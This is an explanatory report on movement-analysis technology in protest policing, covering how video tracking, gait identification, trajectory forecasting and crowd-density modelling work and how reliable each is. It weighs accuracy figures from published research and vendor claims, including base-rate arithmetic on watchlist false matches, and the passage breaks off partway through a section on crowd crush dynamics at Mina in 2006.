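# Gait identification, crowd prediction and anomaly detection in protest policing

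## What is movement analysis, and how does it differ from identifying someone?

Movement analysis is software that draws conclusions from how people move, whether or not it identifies them. Police forces, transport operators and people responsible for safety at large events usually use it on video from street cameras. One branch, gait identification, matches a person's walk to a stored record to find out who they are. The other branches estimate where people will go next, measure crowds, or flag movement that looks out of place, all without identifying anyone. Crowd measurements can still matter a great deal at a demonstration, since a figure that shows stewards a square is dangerously full can also help a police commander decide which street to close.

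Biometric identification, such as face recognition, establishes who someone is by comparing bodily or behavioural features with a database. Gait identification does this by analysing how someone walks, so it is both movement analysis and biometric identification. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, makes a similar distinction between the two categories. Its *Synthèse des références juridiques applicables* (2024) puts "augmented" cameras, whose software analyses shapes, objects or movements, under one set of rules and devices meant to identify a particular person under another.

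### One street camera, step by step

When a fixed camera films a shopping street from above, a program called a detector draws a box around each person it finds in every frame and gives the box a confidence score. It may also compute an appearance feature, a list of numbers that summarises how the image inside the box looks. At this stage, nothing links a woman's box in one frame to her box in the next.

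The second step makes that connection and produces a track, the series of positions over time that software assigns to one person or vehicle. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimal version called SORT. For each existing track, SORT estimates where the box should be in the new frame if the person keeps walking at the same velocity. It then compares each estimated box with each new box from the detector by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. A standard matching algorithm picks the best overall pairing, and each matched box joins its track. A box that matches nothing starts a provisional track, which is confirmed only after a minimum number of frames. If a man walks behind a bus, the tracker projects his last known motion forward for a set number of frames and tries to match him when he comes out. Past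 that limit, it closes the track and treats him as a new person if he reappears.

SORT does all this using only motion and geometry. Later trackers such as BoT-SORT add appearance features, which help when people overlap. This affects privacy because a system that stores a numerical summary of a person's appearance as well as their position retains much more about them than one that stores only positions, though neither links the data to a name.

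Tracking is also further from solved than polished demos suggest. Yang and colleagues note that developers have tested many trackers mainly on videos in which people move in straight lines and look different from one another. Marchers in similar dark clothes who turn and run when a police line advances are harder to track.

The positions described so far are positions in the image. The software has to convert them to ground positions before it can measure distances in metres, speeds or people per square metre. It usually uses a homography, a formula that maps points on a flat surface in the image to points on a plan of the same surface. Someone calibrates it by marking the same spots in the image and on the plan. *Attribute-Aware Crowd Generation* (2026) matched ground points in video frames to Google Earth images by hand, then checked the scale by examining the resulting walking speeds.

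Small calibration mistakes grow quickly with distance. Szulc and Iwanowski (2026), in *Analytical Modeling and Correction of Distance Error in Homography-Based Ground-Plane Mapping*, derive the rule. Let *v* be the image row where a person's feet touch the ground and *h* the row of the horizon. The distance from the camera is then roughly

*Y* ≈ *K* / (*v* − *h*),

where *K* is a constant for the scene. Rows close to the horizon each cover a long stretch of ground. If a careless calibration shifts the horizon by a small amount *ε*, the distance error comes to about (*ε*/*K*) × *Y*², so it rises with the square of the distance. An error of 10 centimetres at 10 metres becomes 2.5 metres at 50 metres. In simulations with a virtual camera mounted 4 metres up, Szulc and Iwanowski cut the error by a median of 90% using three reference points, although in 7% of cases the correction brought no gain.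 For crowd safety this is more than a technicality, because density is people per square metre and the far end of a square is where the metres are least certain.

The method also assumes flat ground, which *On-the-Fly Homographies Calibration for Multi-Camera Tracking* (2026) lists as a limitation. A single homography cannot place people accurately where the ground is not flat.

Several cameras can share one ground plan. *MVTrajecter* (2025) describes a system that takes synchronised views of the same area and builds the tracks directly on the plan, so a person hidden from one camera may still be visible to another. Where two views overlap, the software relies mainly on position to decide whether two boxes show the same person. It has to use clothing, build or gait instead when there is a gap between cameras. Matching people across such a gap is one form of re-identification, which means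 linking a nameless track back to a person, or to the same person on another camera or day.

### Four inferences from the same footage

Once the software has tracked a person, an operator can use gait identification to try to establish who they are. The software takes the sequence of images along the track, usually a short clip, and compares the walking pattern with stored examples. It needs the images because the dots on the ground plan do not show how the limbs and body move. Without a database of known people, it can only report that two clips seem to show the same walker. Researchers build such databases with volunteers. *GaitFace* (2026) draws on face and gait recordings of 70 consenting participants, made at distances of up to 100 metres to imitate border surveillance. A police force would need recordings of the people it wanted to find.

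Trajectory prediction estimates where a tracked person or a crowd will be next, and it doesn't require knowing who anyone is. For an individual, the input is a list of past ground positions and the output is a list of future ones. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) describes a typical set-up in which the model receives eight positions covering 1.6 seconds, along with information about the crossing and nearby traffic, and returns twelve positions covering the next 2.4 seconds.

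Crowd analytics measures or forecasts the number, density, speed and direction of people, and it can discard the data on individuals once it has added them up. The CNIL gives the example of a metro operator that counts passengers by camera and shows travellers which carriages are emptiest. The regulator can treat this as statistics if the results are anonymous and nobody uses the system to make immediate operational decisions. A control room that sends officers to a junction because the density there has passed a threshold may use very similar software, but it is using the result to make an immediate operational decision.

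The remaining inference is whether a movement is unusual. Anomaly detection flags movement that breaks a set rule or departs from a learned pattern of normal movement. Someone might set a rule that walking against the flow in a one-way corridor raises an alert. To learn a pattern, software models ordinary footage, then scores how far new footage departs from it. Neither approach requires identifying anyone, but both require a decision about what counts as normal, which depends on the place. *Human-Centric Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos Using YOLO-World and Spatio-Temporal Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of shooting, which is routine in a gun club but alarming almost everywhere else. Similarly, a march of several thousand people down the middle of a road differs sharply from what a traffic camera records on other days, but the marchers may be doing nothing unlawful.

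Of the four, only gait identification needs a database of known people. The other three do not guarantee lasting anonymity. An officer can approach someone the system is tracking without a name and ask for identification, or run the stored footage through a face or gait system the next day. The risk of later identification depends largely on what the operator keeps and for how long.

### Drones, phones and number plates

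Drones can also supply tracks, including from places without street cameras, and much of the processing is the same. In *Mobile Traffic Camera Calibration from Road Geometry for UAV-Based Traffic Surveillance* (2026), an operator marks lane lines and crossings in the drone's picture, and the software uses them to lay out a ground plan, about 24 by 90 metres in one case. According to the CNIL, French law allowed authorities to run movement-analysis software on footage from both drones and fixed cameras for the 2024 Olympics.

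Number-plate readers produce a sparser track. According to the CNIL's *Mettre en place des dispositifs vidéo conformes* (2024), each reader can record a plate, a time and a location. A series of these records shows roughly where a vehicle has been. The track is hardly anonymous, because police can look up the vehicle's registered keeper. A phone can report its position all day, indoors and out, without any camera, and a trace that returns to the same house every night is strong evidence of who owns the phone.

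Movement analysis records movement that has happened or is happening, unlike protest forecasting, in which analysts use social media posts to estimate whether a demonstration will take place.

### Two meanings of "dual-use"

In ordinary speech, a dual-use tool is one that serves both safety and policing. *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* (Koebler, 2026) describes a dashboard that Flock, a US surveillance company, sells to police. It combines plate readers, drones, gunshot detectors, emergency-call data and other cameras. In a 2025 webinar, Flock staff recommended it for emergencies, fireworks displays, parades, bike races and protests. The presenter described using live video to follow a No Kings march, one of a series of demonstrations against the Trump administration, as it crossed a park. The presenter also described watching for blocked traffic that might lead to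 road rage. It is hard to tell from this description where the safety function stops.

Searches on Flock's plate-reader network were similarly mixed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, found that many officers had entered terms such as "protest" without stating a crime, while a few were investigating either threats against protesters or drivers who had steered into crowds.

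Export law uses "dual-use" more narrowly. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the official summary of the European Union's rules, defines dual-use items, including software, as those "that can be used for both civil and military purposes". A crowd-monitoring program that works equally well at a concert and at a demonstration is dual-use in the broader sense, but that alone does not make it dual-use under export law. The two senses overlap somewhat, because the same EU rules also require a licence for cyber-surveillance items likely to be used for internal repression.

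### Why a good detector can be wrong nearly every time

Three measures describe how accurately a system raises alerts. Recall is the share of real events that produce an alert. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that produce an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and it matters most to someone the police have just stopped.

Precision depends partly on how common the real events are, which is outside the software's control. Suppose a city's cameras produce 1,000,000 tracks, of which 10 belong to people who pose a real threat. A system with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 9 of those 10 tracks. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,990, producing about 10,000 false alerts. Its precision would be 9 divided by roughly 10,009, or about 0.09%.

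Such a system has sorted 99% of the tracks correctly, and a seller could advertise it as 99% accurate. A system that never raised an alert would be 99.999% accurate. Catching all 10 threats would raise precision only to 0.1%. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to about one in 110,000. The same software would have a precision of about 48% if 10,000 of the million tracks involved the event it was meant to detect. A tool that detects ordinary congestion may therefore be useful, while one that tries to detect attackers with the same error rates is close to useless.

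Statisticians call neglecting this effect the base-rate fallacy. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar and colleagues, 2025) discusses it for the EU's automated screening of airline booking data, where an assumed accuracy of 99.9% would still produce some 500,000 false positives a year. To deal with this, the EU has a person review every match. Human review filters out errors but takes time. At one minute per alert, the imaginary city above would need about 167 hours of checking to find its nine real cases.

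Requiring several suspicious signs at once sometimes reduces false alarms, but Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, shows how it can fail with location data. If 1,000 map cells are each linked to some past crime, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of turning up in each one, the odds of that person matching 15 cells chosen in advance are about 3 in 10³⁵. But a system that flags anyone who matches *any* 15 of the 1,000 will flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million, because the average resident matches five cells by chance.

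The calculation assumes that people are independent of one another, but demonstrators are not. Pollanen expects large gatherings to produce more false alerts than estimated. However, dependence alone would cluster the alerts without changing their average number. A rule that counts presence at the gathering as suspicious would also raise that number, and the extra alerts would all fall on people who were there.

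Published evaluations often omit precision at the threshold where officials act, which is needed to judge any of this. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) notes that major validation studies of the risk scores used in US pretrial decisions typically report how well a score ranks people, but rarely report that precision.

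## How reliably can a person be identified by gait?

Most published work on gait reports rank-1 accuracy, which is how often the top match in a closed list of known people is the right person. The best systems now score above 90% on staged recordings and above 80% on footage from ordinary surveillance cameras when they are trained and tested on the same collection of footage. Accuracy drops steeply on unfamiliar cameras, and rank-1 scores are weak evidence of how well police could find wanted people in a passing crowd.

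### From a walk to a list of numbers

A gait system starts with a short clip of one tracked person, ideally covering at least one full walking cycle of two steps. In each frame, the software separates the body from the background and keeps only the silhouette, a black-and-white picture that may measure 64 by 44 pixels. Some systems estimate a skeleton instead, often as the positions of 17 joints. A neural network then converts the sequence into a list of numbers called a signature. During training, developers adjust the network until clips of the same person produce similar signatures and clips of different people produce dissimilar ones.

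One common way to compare a new signature *a* with a stored signature *b* is cosine similarity,

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which equals 1 when the two lists of numbers are proportional and falls as they diverge. In a rank-1 test, the system returns whoever has the highest score. A police search also needs a threshold, a score below which the system reports no match.

Older systems made do without neural networks. The gait energy image, for example, is the average of the silhouettes in a clip,

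*G*(*x*, *y*) = (1/*T*) Σ *B*ₜ(*x*, *y*),

where *T* is the number of frames and *B*ₜ is 1 where frame *t* shows the body and 0 elsewhere. The torso comes out white and the swinging legs come out grey. Averaging is cheap, but as Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DPAGait*, point out, it loses the finer timing of the movement.

GaitSet (2019) kept the silhouettes separate and treated them as an unordered set. Its network extracts features from each frame and keeps the strongest response across all frames, so it can handle clips of any length. As methods multiplied, it became hard to tell which improvements were real. In *OpenGait* (2022), Fan, Liang and colleagues built a common code base, retested existing methods and derived a simple model called GaitBase. They also acknowledged that gait recognition performed poorly outside the laboratory. A deeper successor, DeepGaitV2, is now a standard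 point of comparison.

The latest systems use large vision models trained on huge collections of general images. BigGait and BiggerGait feed colour video through one such model, DINOv2, and learn to pick out the features that distinguish people. *Identity World Model* (Ye, Narayan and Patel, 2026) describes IDWorld, a system that takes one clip and predicts the features the same person would produce in a plain grey outfit, from the side, from behind, as a bare silhouette and in a close-up of the head. When comparing two clips, it weights these predictions according to how the clips differ. The computation takes about 6 milliseconds per frame on a high-end chip, so speed is no longer much of an obstacle.

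It is debatable whether all of these systems identify people by gait, because a good part of the accuracy seems to come from how people look rather than how they move. *MHRGait* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that receives only 184 numbers per frame describing the pose of the body and hands, with no outline or clothing. It reached 68.2% on CCPG, a dataset in which people change clothes. DeepGaitV2, which uses silhouettes and therefore body shape, reached 83.3%, and IDWorld, which uses colour video, reached 94.8%. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough. In one of IDWorld's published examples, the system correctly matched a clip of someone sitting, and therefore showing no gait, to a clip of the same person walking.

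*On Denoising Walking Videos for Gait Recognition* (2025) gives a related warning that two popular colour-video datasets leave faces and shoes visible and unchanged between clips, so a model may score well by recognising those. Which cue the model used matters for claims that the technique works on people who cover their faces and change their clothes, though it may make little difference to a person identified in the street.

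### Scores on the main datasets

Much of the published evidence comes from five datasets. The table shows the size of each, with training and test sets combined, using figures from *Silhouette-based Gait Foundation Model* (Ye, Fan and colleagues, 2025).

| Dataset | Size | Setting | High rank-1 result, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-B | 124 people, 13,607 clips | Laboratory, 11 angles; normal walking, bag, coat | 95.7% |
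| OU-MVLP | 10,307 people, 267,388 clips | Laboratory, 14 angles; normal walking | 93.5% |
| CCPG | 200 people, 16,365 clips | Staged, with changes of clothes and bags | 94.8% |
| Gait3D | 4,000 people, 25,309 clips | 39 surveillance cameras in a supermarket | 85.6% |
| GREW | 26,000 people, 126,887 clips | Unstaged video from many cameras | 81.2% |

The CASIA-B figure is for Origins-T, a 2025 method that Duan and colleagues include in their comparison on a reprocessed version of the dataset. The OU-MVLP result comes from *Two-Stage Multi-View Gait Recognition with a Re-Embedding Network* (2026), the Gait3D result from Lin and colleagues, and the GREW result from *Gait Recognition via Collaborating Discriminative and Generative Diffusion Models* (2025). Progress on GREW has been uneven. SkeletonGait++, a 2024 system that combines silhouettes with skeletons, had already reached 85.8%.

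These percentages are not directly comparable, because a CCPG test involves 100 people and a GREW test involves 6,000. Identifying the right person among 6,000 is much harder.

### What goes wrong on unfamiliar streets

Accuracy falls most when a system is used on footage unlike its training data. Ye, Fan and colleagues report that DeepGaitV2, trained on CASIA-B, identified 93.8% of people walking normally in that laboratory dataset and 12.1% of shoppers in Gait3D. Training the same network on Gait3D raised the second figure to 73.4%. A police force could therefore recover much of the lost accuracy by training on labelled footage from its own cameras, but it would need footage of many people; Gait3D provides 3,000 for training.

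Training larger models on more data helps to some extent. Ye, Fan and colleagues trained a much larger model, FoundationGait, on more than 2 million walking sequences without labels identifying the walkers. It reached 48.0% on Gait3D with no further tuning, although its training data included other shoppers from the same dataset. After further training, the model also screened adolescents for scoliosis, a curvature of the spine, with 97.0% accuracy, so stored gait recordings may contain medical information too.

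The 2026 test on the border-surveillance recordings in *GaitFace* is closer to what an agency would get by installing existing software. Researchers took one normal walking sequence per person from a first session and tried to recognise the same 70 people several weeks later. No model averaged 30% in any condition. DeepGaitV2 did best from the ground, at 28.7% for normal walking, and GaitBase did best from a third-floor camera, at 26.8%. Random guessing would give 1.4%, so the signatures carried some information, but far too little to identify people reliably. BiggerGait, which averages 93.3% on CCPG when trained on that dataset, scored 8.8% from the third floor and 3.2% from the ground.

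The GaitFace test can't isolate the effect of time on gait, because weather, clothing and distance also varied, and the ground camera was in a different place in the second session. But a real search for a suspect would combine the same difficulties.

Other experiments separate the causes better:

- **Clothes and bags.** Clothes do far more damage than bags. On SUSTech1K, a dataset of 1,050 people, the combined silhouette-and-pose system of Duan and colleagues scored 93.3% for normal walking, 92.0% with a bag and 71.8% with changed clothing.
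- **Darkness.** The same system fell to 57.2% at night. DeepGaitV2, which relies on silhouettes alone, fell from 87.4% to 28.8%.
- **Viewpoint.** On OU-MVLP, the two-stage system scored 96.9% at its best oblique angle and 83.5% from the front. A camera directly overhead is much worse. On another dataset, Ye, Narayan and Patel measured 87.2% across all angles and 40.1% from straight above, before adding their predicted views.
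- **Obstruction.** In *Occluded Gait Recognition with Mixture of Experts* (2026), GaitBase averaged 83.9% with a clear view and between 74.4% and 78.3% under three kinds of obstruction. In the worst combination, with changed clothes as well, it scored 57.5%.

The evidence on obstruction is mixed. On SUSTech1K, systems do slightly better on obstructed clips than on normal ones, so the effect must depend heavily on how researchers stage the obstruction. In a dense march, other people may hide someone's legs for several walking cycles in a row. Marchers also shuffle, stop and sometimes run. *Critical review of the use and scientific basis of forensic gait analysis* (van Mastrigt, Celie and colleagues, 2018), a study led from the Netherlands Forensic Institute, reports that speed strongly affects gait.

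After training on a different dataset, IDWorld identified only 39.4% of people in CCPG who had changed their whole outfit, but 95.8% of those who had changed only a bag. Most marchers wear the same clothes all afternoon, so following an unnamed person from camera to camera during a demonstration is a much more realistic use of these systems than recognising them in different clothes a month later. Success is still far from certain in messy footage. On MEVID, where 33 cameras recorded 158 people who also sat, turned and changed outfits, IDWorld had a rank-1 accuracy of 64.6% even after training on that dataset.

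### Recognition from a kilometre away

The United States has funded the most ambitious long-range work through BRIAR, a programme of the intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) describes the programme's aim as recognising people from 300 metres or more, through turbulent air, and from watchtowers or drones. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) reports results for FarSight, a system that combines face, gait and body shape. The BRIAR recordings include distances of up to 1,000 metres and steep camera angles.

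When difficult clips were compared with lists of about 880 people, FarSight's gait component placed the right person among its top 20 candidates 90.6% of the time where faces were unusable and 93.2% of the time where faces were visible. Its predecessor's rate was about 49%. This is a real advance for an analyst with time to examine 20 candidates. But 20 names is over 2% of a list of 880, and the same fraction of a list of 300,000 would be about 6,800 names.

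Liu and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the person in the clip may not be on the list. They set the threshold so that 1% of searches for unlisted people produced a false alarm. At that setting, gait alone missed 78.3% of listed people where faces were unusable and 75.9% where faces were visible. Combining all three traits reduced the misses to 69.3% and 44.9%, respectively. On the same kind of footage, the same gait component appears to succeed nine times in ten when it does not have to reject unlisted people.

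### Wanted lists and passing crowds

Rank-1 accuracy does not test whether a system can tell that a person is unknown. Everyone in the test is on the list, so the system can always return its best guess. *RealGait* (2022) formalizes this using a measure of how often a system detects and correctly identifies listed people while falsely accepting a given share of strangers. Rank-1 accuracy equals that measure when the system accepts 100% of strangers. On a street where almost everyone is a stranger, that setting would attach a wanted person's name to every passer-by.

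Watrix, a Chinese company founded in 2016, grew out of the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2018 it advertised 94% accuracy and said it could search an hour of video in ten minutes, according to Biometric Update's *Watrix raises 14m releases gait recognition solution*. By 2019 its chief executive, Huang Yongzhen, was claiming up to 96% accuracy, and the company gave a range of up to 50 metres, according to Biometric Update's *Chinese police using Watrix gait biometrics as company plans major funding round*. Huang said in an interview for the South China Morning Post's *Chinese police test gait-recognition technology from AI start-up Watrix* that police had run trials on the streets of Beijing, Shanghai and Chongqing, and that the company was helping police track suspects from a robbery.

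These are a vendor's claims, and an accuracy figure alone doesn't show what footage was tested, how many people were on the list or how often the system made false matches. The figures would be ordinary for a laboratory test of the period. In a comparison by Ye, Fan and colleagues, GaitSet scores 95.8% for normal walking on CASIA-B but 40.5% on Gait3D, even after training on that dataset. Watrix's software may have been better than GaitSet, but no public test shows 96% accuracy on a city street.

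Little has emerged about what police did with the software afterwards, including whether the three city trials led to routine use. Results from the trials do not appear to be public, and the newest item shown in the news list on Biometric Update's company profile, *Watrix Technology*, dates from February 2019.

Huang told the South China Morning Post that China had about 300,000 wanted people at large, which makes a useful size for an illustration. Suppose a system compares each passer-by with *N* wanted people, and each comparison with the wrong person has a probability *f* of producing a false match. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that an innocent passer-by matches at least one wanted person is

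*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ.

With *N* = 300,000 and a false-match rate of one in a million, *P* is about 26%. In a march of 10,000 people, none of them wanted, about 2,600 would match somebody on the list. With a false-match rate of one in 100,000, *P* is about 95%, and the average marcher would match three wanted people. To reduce *P* to one in 1,000, the system would need a false-match rate of about one in 300 million.

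The BRIAR test allows a rough estimate for real systems. A 1% false-alarm rate against about 880 people corresponds to one false match in roughly 88,000 comparisons, again assuming independence. At that threshold, with a list of 300,000 people, FarSight's gait component would wrongly match about 97% of innocent passers-by and still miss about three-quarters of the wanted people who walked past. Raising the threshold would reduce false matches but increase misses.

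Real comparisons are not independent, because some people have a common build and an ordinary walk, and a blurred clip may resemble many stored signatures at once. As with Pollanen's location alerts, this clusters the false matches without changing their average number. Fewer than 26% of passers-by might match someone, but those who did would match repeatedly, perhaps every time they passed a camera.

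The length of the watchlist matters as much as the quality of the software. With 300 names and a false-match rate of one in a million per comparison, the software would wrongly match only about three people in a march of 10,000. *VoxWatch* (Peri, Sadjadi and Garcia-Romero, 2023) describes a similar pattern in voice recognition, where false alarms rise as a watchlist grows because a stranger's best match score tends to rise as they are compared with more people. Gait identification is therefore far more plausible for a short list of suspects in one robbery than for a national list of fugitives, provided police have footage of the suspects walking.

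### Checking a match by eye, and in court

Gait gives an officer little information for checking a match, though police often answer worries about false matches by promising that an officer will review each one. Van Mastrigt and colleagues cite experiments in which friends tried to recognise one another from films that showed only the movement of their joints. They succeeded 36% to 38% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. For strangers, people did no better than chance. Trained analysts do better with ordinary video. In one study, they correctly judged which of five walkers, if any, matched a target in 71% of cases.

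By the 2018 review by Van Mastrigt and colleagues, British criminal courts had nevertheless heard gait evidence for more than 15 years and Danish ones for more than 10. An analyst usually compares footage of the perpetrator with footage of a suspect and scores features such as arm swing, foot angle and trunk sway. The review followed criticism of Canadian courts by Edmond and Cunliffe, who doubted that the method was valid or that judges could assess the experts. Van Mastrigt and colleagues noted that this criticism drew on only two cases, but they largely shared the concern. They concluded that the scientific basis was limited and that gait should serve only as supporting evidence of relatively low weight.

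Part of their reasoning is that the measurement error is about as large as the differences an expert would be trying to detect. Joint angles vary by about 1 to 3 degrees when one person walks repeatedly at a steady speed, and by about 2 to 8 degrees between people. Laboratory equipment measures most of these angles to within about 5 degrees, and surveillance video is less precise. A later systematic review of nine studies, *Forensic podiatry in the identification of gait by CCTV*, found too little conclusive evidence that angular measurements are reliable.

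An expert can avoid claiming that a walk is unique by giving a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing these features if the two walkers are the same person, divided by the probability if they are different people. The second probability requires data on how common each feature is. Van Mastrigt and colleagues found only one published forensic database, in which a single analyst had scored 1,007 people in the United Kingdom by watching them walk past. The database also doesn't show how often features occur together. If 10% of people turn their feet outward and 10% sway, then 1% do both if the features are independent, but 10% do both if the features always occur together. An expert who wrongly assumed independence could therefore overstate the evidence tenfold.

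Automated systems might eventually do better than observers, since researchers can test them on thousands of people and publish the error rates. In 2018 van Mastrigt and colleagues knew of no criminal case that had used a fully automated system. A more recent survey, *A comprehensive review of gait analysis using deep learning approaches*, still lists a lack of standards as a problem and calls for tests that imitate real events and measure the errors. A test relevant to a court would use footage as poor as that in the case.

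## How far ahead can the movement of people and crowds be predicted?

Software can forecast a pedestrian's position about five seconds ahead, on average to within a metre. The forecast is badly wrong when the person turns, and it gets worse quickly beyond those few seconds. Signs of danger in a crowd can appear much earlier. Before a crush at the Hajj in 2006, they were visible on video ten minutes and even half an hour ahead, although researchers only found them afterwards.

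### From social forces to neural networks

Helbing and Molnár (1995), in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, wrote the rules of walking as an equation of motion. A pedestrian in their model moves as if forces were acting on the body, although these "forces" stand for motives. In simplified notation,

d**w**/d*t* = (*v*⁰**e** − **v**)/*τ* + **F**(people) + **F**(walls) + **F**(attractions) + noise.

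The left side is the rate at which the walker's preferred velocity **w** changes. The first term on the right steers the walker towards a destination. In this term, **e** is the direction of the next point on the route, *v*⁰ is the walker's desired speed, **v** is the walker's actual velocity, and *τ* is the time the walker takes to correct a difference between the desired and actual velocities. Helbing and Molnár set *τ* at half a second and gave their simulated walkers an average desired speed of 1.34 metres per second.

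**F**(people) pushes the walker away from others. It fades exponentially, by about 63% for every extra 30 centimetres. The model measures that distance with an ellipse stretched in the other person's direction of travel, since that person needs room for the next step. **F**(walls) works the same way over a shorter range. **F**(attractions) draws the walker towards friends, street performers or shop windows and usually weakens with time. The noise term covers accidents and deliberate departures from the rules. People outside a 200-degree field of view count half as much as those inside it, and no one can walk more than 30% faster than they would like. With the published values, a person trying to walk straight through a wall would stop about 0.6 metres short of it, where the first and third terms cancel.

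The model is simple, but it reproduces patterns seen on real streets. On a simulated walkway 10 metres wide, people walking in opposite directions formed about four lanes, although the equation contains no rule about lanes. At a narrow door, the two groups took turns getting through.

However, the equation takes people's destinations as an input, so it cannot predict where they intend to go. A commander watching people leave a square would mainly want to know that. Helbing and Molnár regarded the choice of destination as a more complex problem, better suited to probabilistic models of decisions.

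Later researchers replaced the hand-written rules with neural networks trained on recorded tracks. Social LSTM (2016) models each pedestrian with a network that updates its memory at every step and shares it with the networks of people nearby. Social GAN (2018) extends the sharing beyond a fixed grid of neighbours and predicts many possible paths for each person. Trajectron++ (2020) represents the scene as a graph of interacting people and vehicles. It also predicts a range of possible paths, and it can account for maps and physical limits such as a car's inability to move sideways.

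### A straight line is hard to beat

Researchers usually compare these models on ETH/UCY, a pair of datasets with 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes, including university campuses and shopping streets. The model receives eight positions covering 3.2 seconds and forecasts the next twelve, covering 4.8 seconds. Developers train it on four scenes and test it on the fifth. If **p**ₜ is the person's true position at step *t* and **q**ₜ the forecast, the two standard errors are

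average displacement error = (1/12) Σ |**q**ₜ − **p**ₜ|,

final displacement error = |**q**₁₂ − **p**₁₂|.

The average error covers the whole path, while the final error covers only where the person ends up.

In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) tested a very simple forecast that repeats a person's last step twelve times. It needs no training and does not account for other people in the scene. The error in its final predicted position averaged 0.83 metres, compared with 0.91 metres for RED, the best learned model that made a single forecast.

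| Method | Forecasts per person | Average error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM network | 1 | 0.99 m | 2.08 m |
| RED | 1 | 0.44 m | 0.91 m |
| Constant velocity | 1 | 0.39 m | 0.83 m |
| Bi-Mamba model, 2026 | 1 | 0.29 m | 0.51 m |
| Social GAN | Best of 20 | 0.32 m | 0.60 m |
| Constant velocity with random changes of direction | Best of 20 | 0.28 m | 0.56 m |

The lower two rows use a more generous score. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the model draws 20 forecasts and the researchers keep the one closest to what the person actually did. This is a fair test of whether a model covers the plausible futures, but a poor measure of how well an operator could use the forecasts, because the operator has to act before knowing which of the 20 is right. Schöller and colleagues demonstrated the weakness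 by adding random angles to the straight-line forecast. The best of 20 such guesses had a lower average error than Social GAN.

Schöller and colleagues found that the networks did so poorly partly because they had memorised the layout of the training scenes. In the scene called Hotel, most people walk up or down the picture, whereas in the other four most walk across it. A basic network trained on those four had an average error of 1.59 metres on Hotel. When the researchers gave it relative movements instead of map positions and rotated the training tracks at random, the error fell to 0.30 metres.

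Networks given only the latest step predicted as well as networks given the full history. Information about neighbours, which is the basis of "social" models, did not help either, even when Schöller and colleagues supplied the true future positions of the twelve nearest people. I would not extend the finding about neighbours to a packed march, though.

The pedestrians in these scenes had only about 11 neighbours on average and mostly walked freely, whereas people in a dense crowd cannot choose their own path.

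Learned models have since achieved lower errors than the constant-velocity model on the same test. *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026) reports a final error of 0.51 metres with a single forecast, 39% below the constant-velocity figure, though different teams ran the two tests. Best-of-20 errors have also fallen. In the ETH scene, the straight line with random angles had a final error of 0.80 metres, while a method compared in *ART* (2026) reached 0.42 metres.

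Some of this progress disappears on unfamiliar footage, as it does for gait identification. *ACME* (2026) trained six models from different periods on ETH/UCY and tested them on a new collection of tracks. Newer models did better than older ones on ETH/UCY, but all six did worse on the new data. For people who were moving, the final error rose by an average of 0.72 metres, which is more than Social GAN's final error in the table.

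### Seconds of forecast, minutes of decision

Low average errors partly reflect the fact that people walk straight most of the time. Someone walking at 1.3 metres per second covers about 6.2 metres in 4.8 seconds. If they turn 30 degrees at the start and the software has forecast a straight line, the final error is

2 × 6.24 × sin 15° ≈ 3.2 metres.

That is nearly four times the constant-velocity average. Better models still have this problem. The Bi-Mamba model predicts the initial direction of a turn correctly but draws too gentle a curve when the person turns sharply. Some turns don't show in the preceding three seconds of movement, because the walker has only just seen a friend or a police line.

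If the person kept walking in the new direction, the 3.2-metre error would grow to about 40 metres after one minute and 200 metres after five. Predicting a route through streets is hardly easier. If a pedestrian reached a junction every minute and the software picked the right exit 80% of the time, it would correctly predict all ten exits in a ten-minute walk about 11% of the time.

Police usually need forecasts that look minutes ahead, because it takes time to move a line of officers across a square or close a station entrance. A five-second forecast is of little use for deciding where to send officers. It is more useful for following someone, whether a tracker has briefly lost them or a drone operator is trying to keep them in the frame. Police who want to know where a march will be in half an hour would learn more from its published route.

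### Density, flow and crowd pressure

A crowd can be easier to forecast than its members because many individual differences cancel out. The basic quantities are density *ρ* and flow *Q*, the number of people crossing each metre of width per second. They are related by

*Q* = *ρV*,

where *V* is the average speed. At two people per square metre walking at 1 metre per second, a street 10 metres wide carries 20 people a second.

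In an enclosed space, density rises whenever more people arrive than leave:

change in density per minute = (arrivals − departures per minute) / area.

Suppose a 500-square-metre forecourt holds three people per square metre and gains 100 more people a minute than it loses. It will reach five per square metre in ten minutes. A 100-square-metre alley with the same starting density and net inflow would reach that level in two minutes. This forecast requires counts at every entrance and a steady net inflow, but not knowledge of where any individual is going. If police close a street because of the forecast, the arrival rate will change.

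Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen (2007), in *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, examined what happens when crowd density keeps rising. They analysed video of the area in front of the Jamarat Bridge at Mina, near Mecca, on 12 January 2006, the day of a fatal crush. Their software extracted more than 30 million positions and velocities from 45 minutes of footage.

The crowd at Mina never stopped completely, even where local density exceeded 10 people per square metre. Engineers had generally assumed that a crowd slows to a halt at some maximum density, like a traffic jam. But above six people per square metre, the local flow did fall to a third or less. People then left the area more slowly than others entered, so the crowd compressed further and the flow stayed low.

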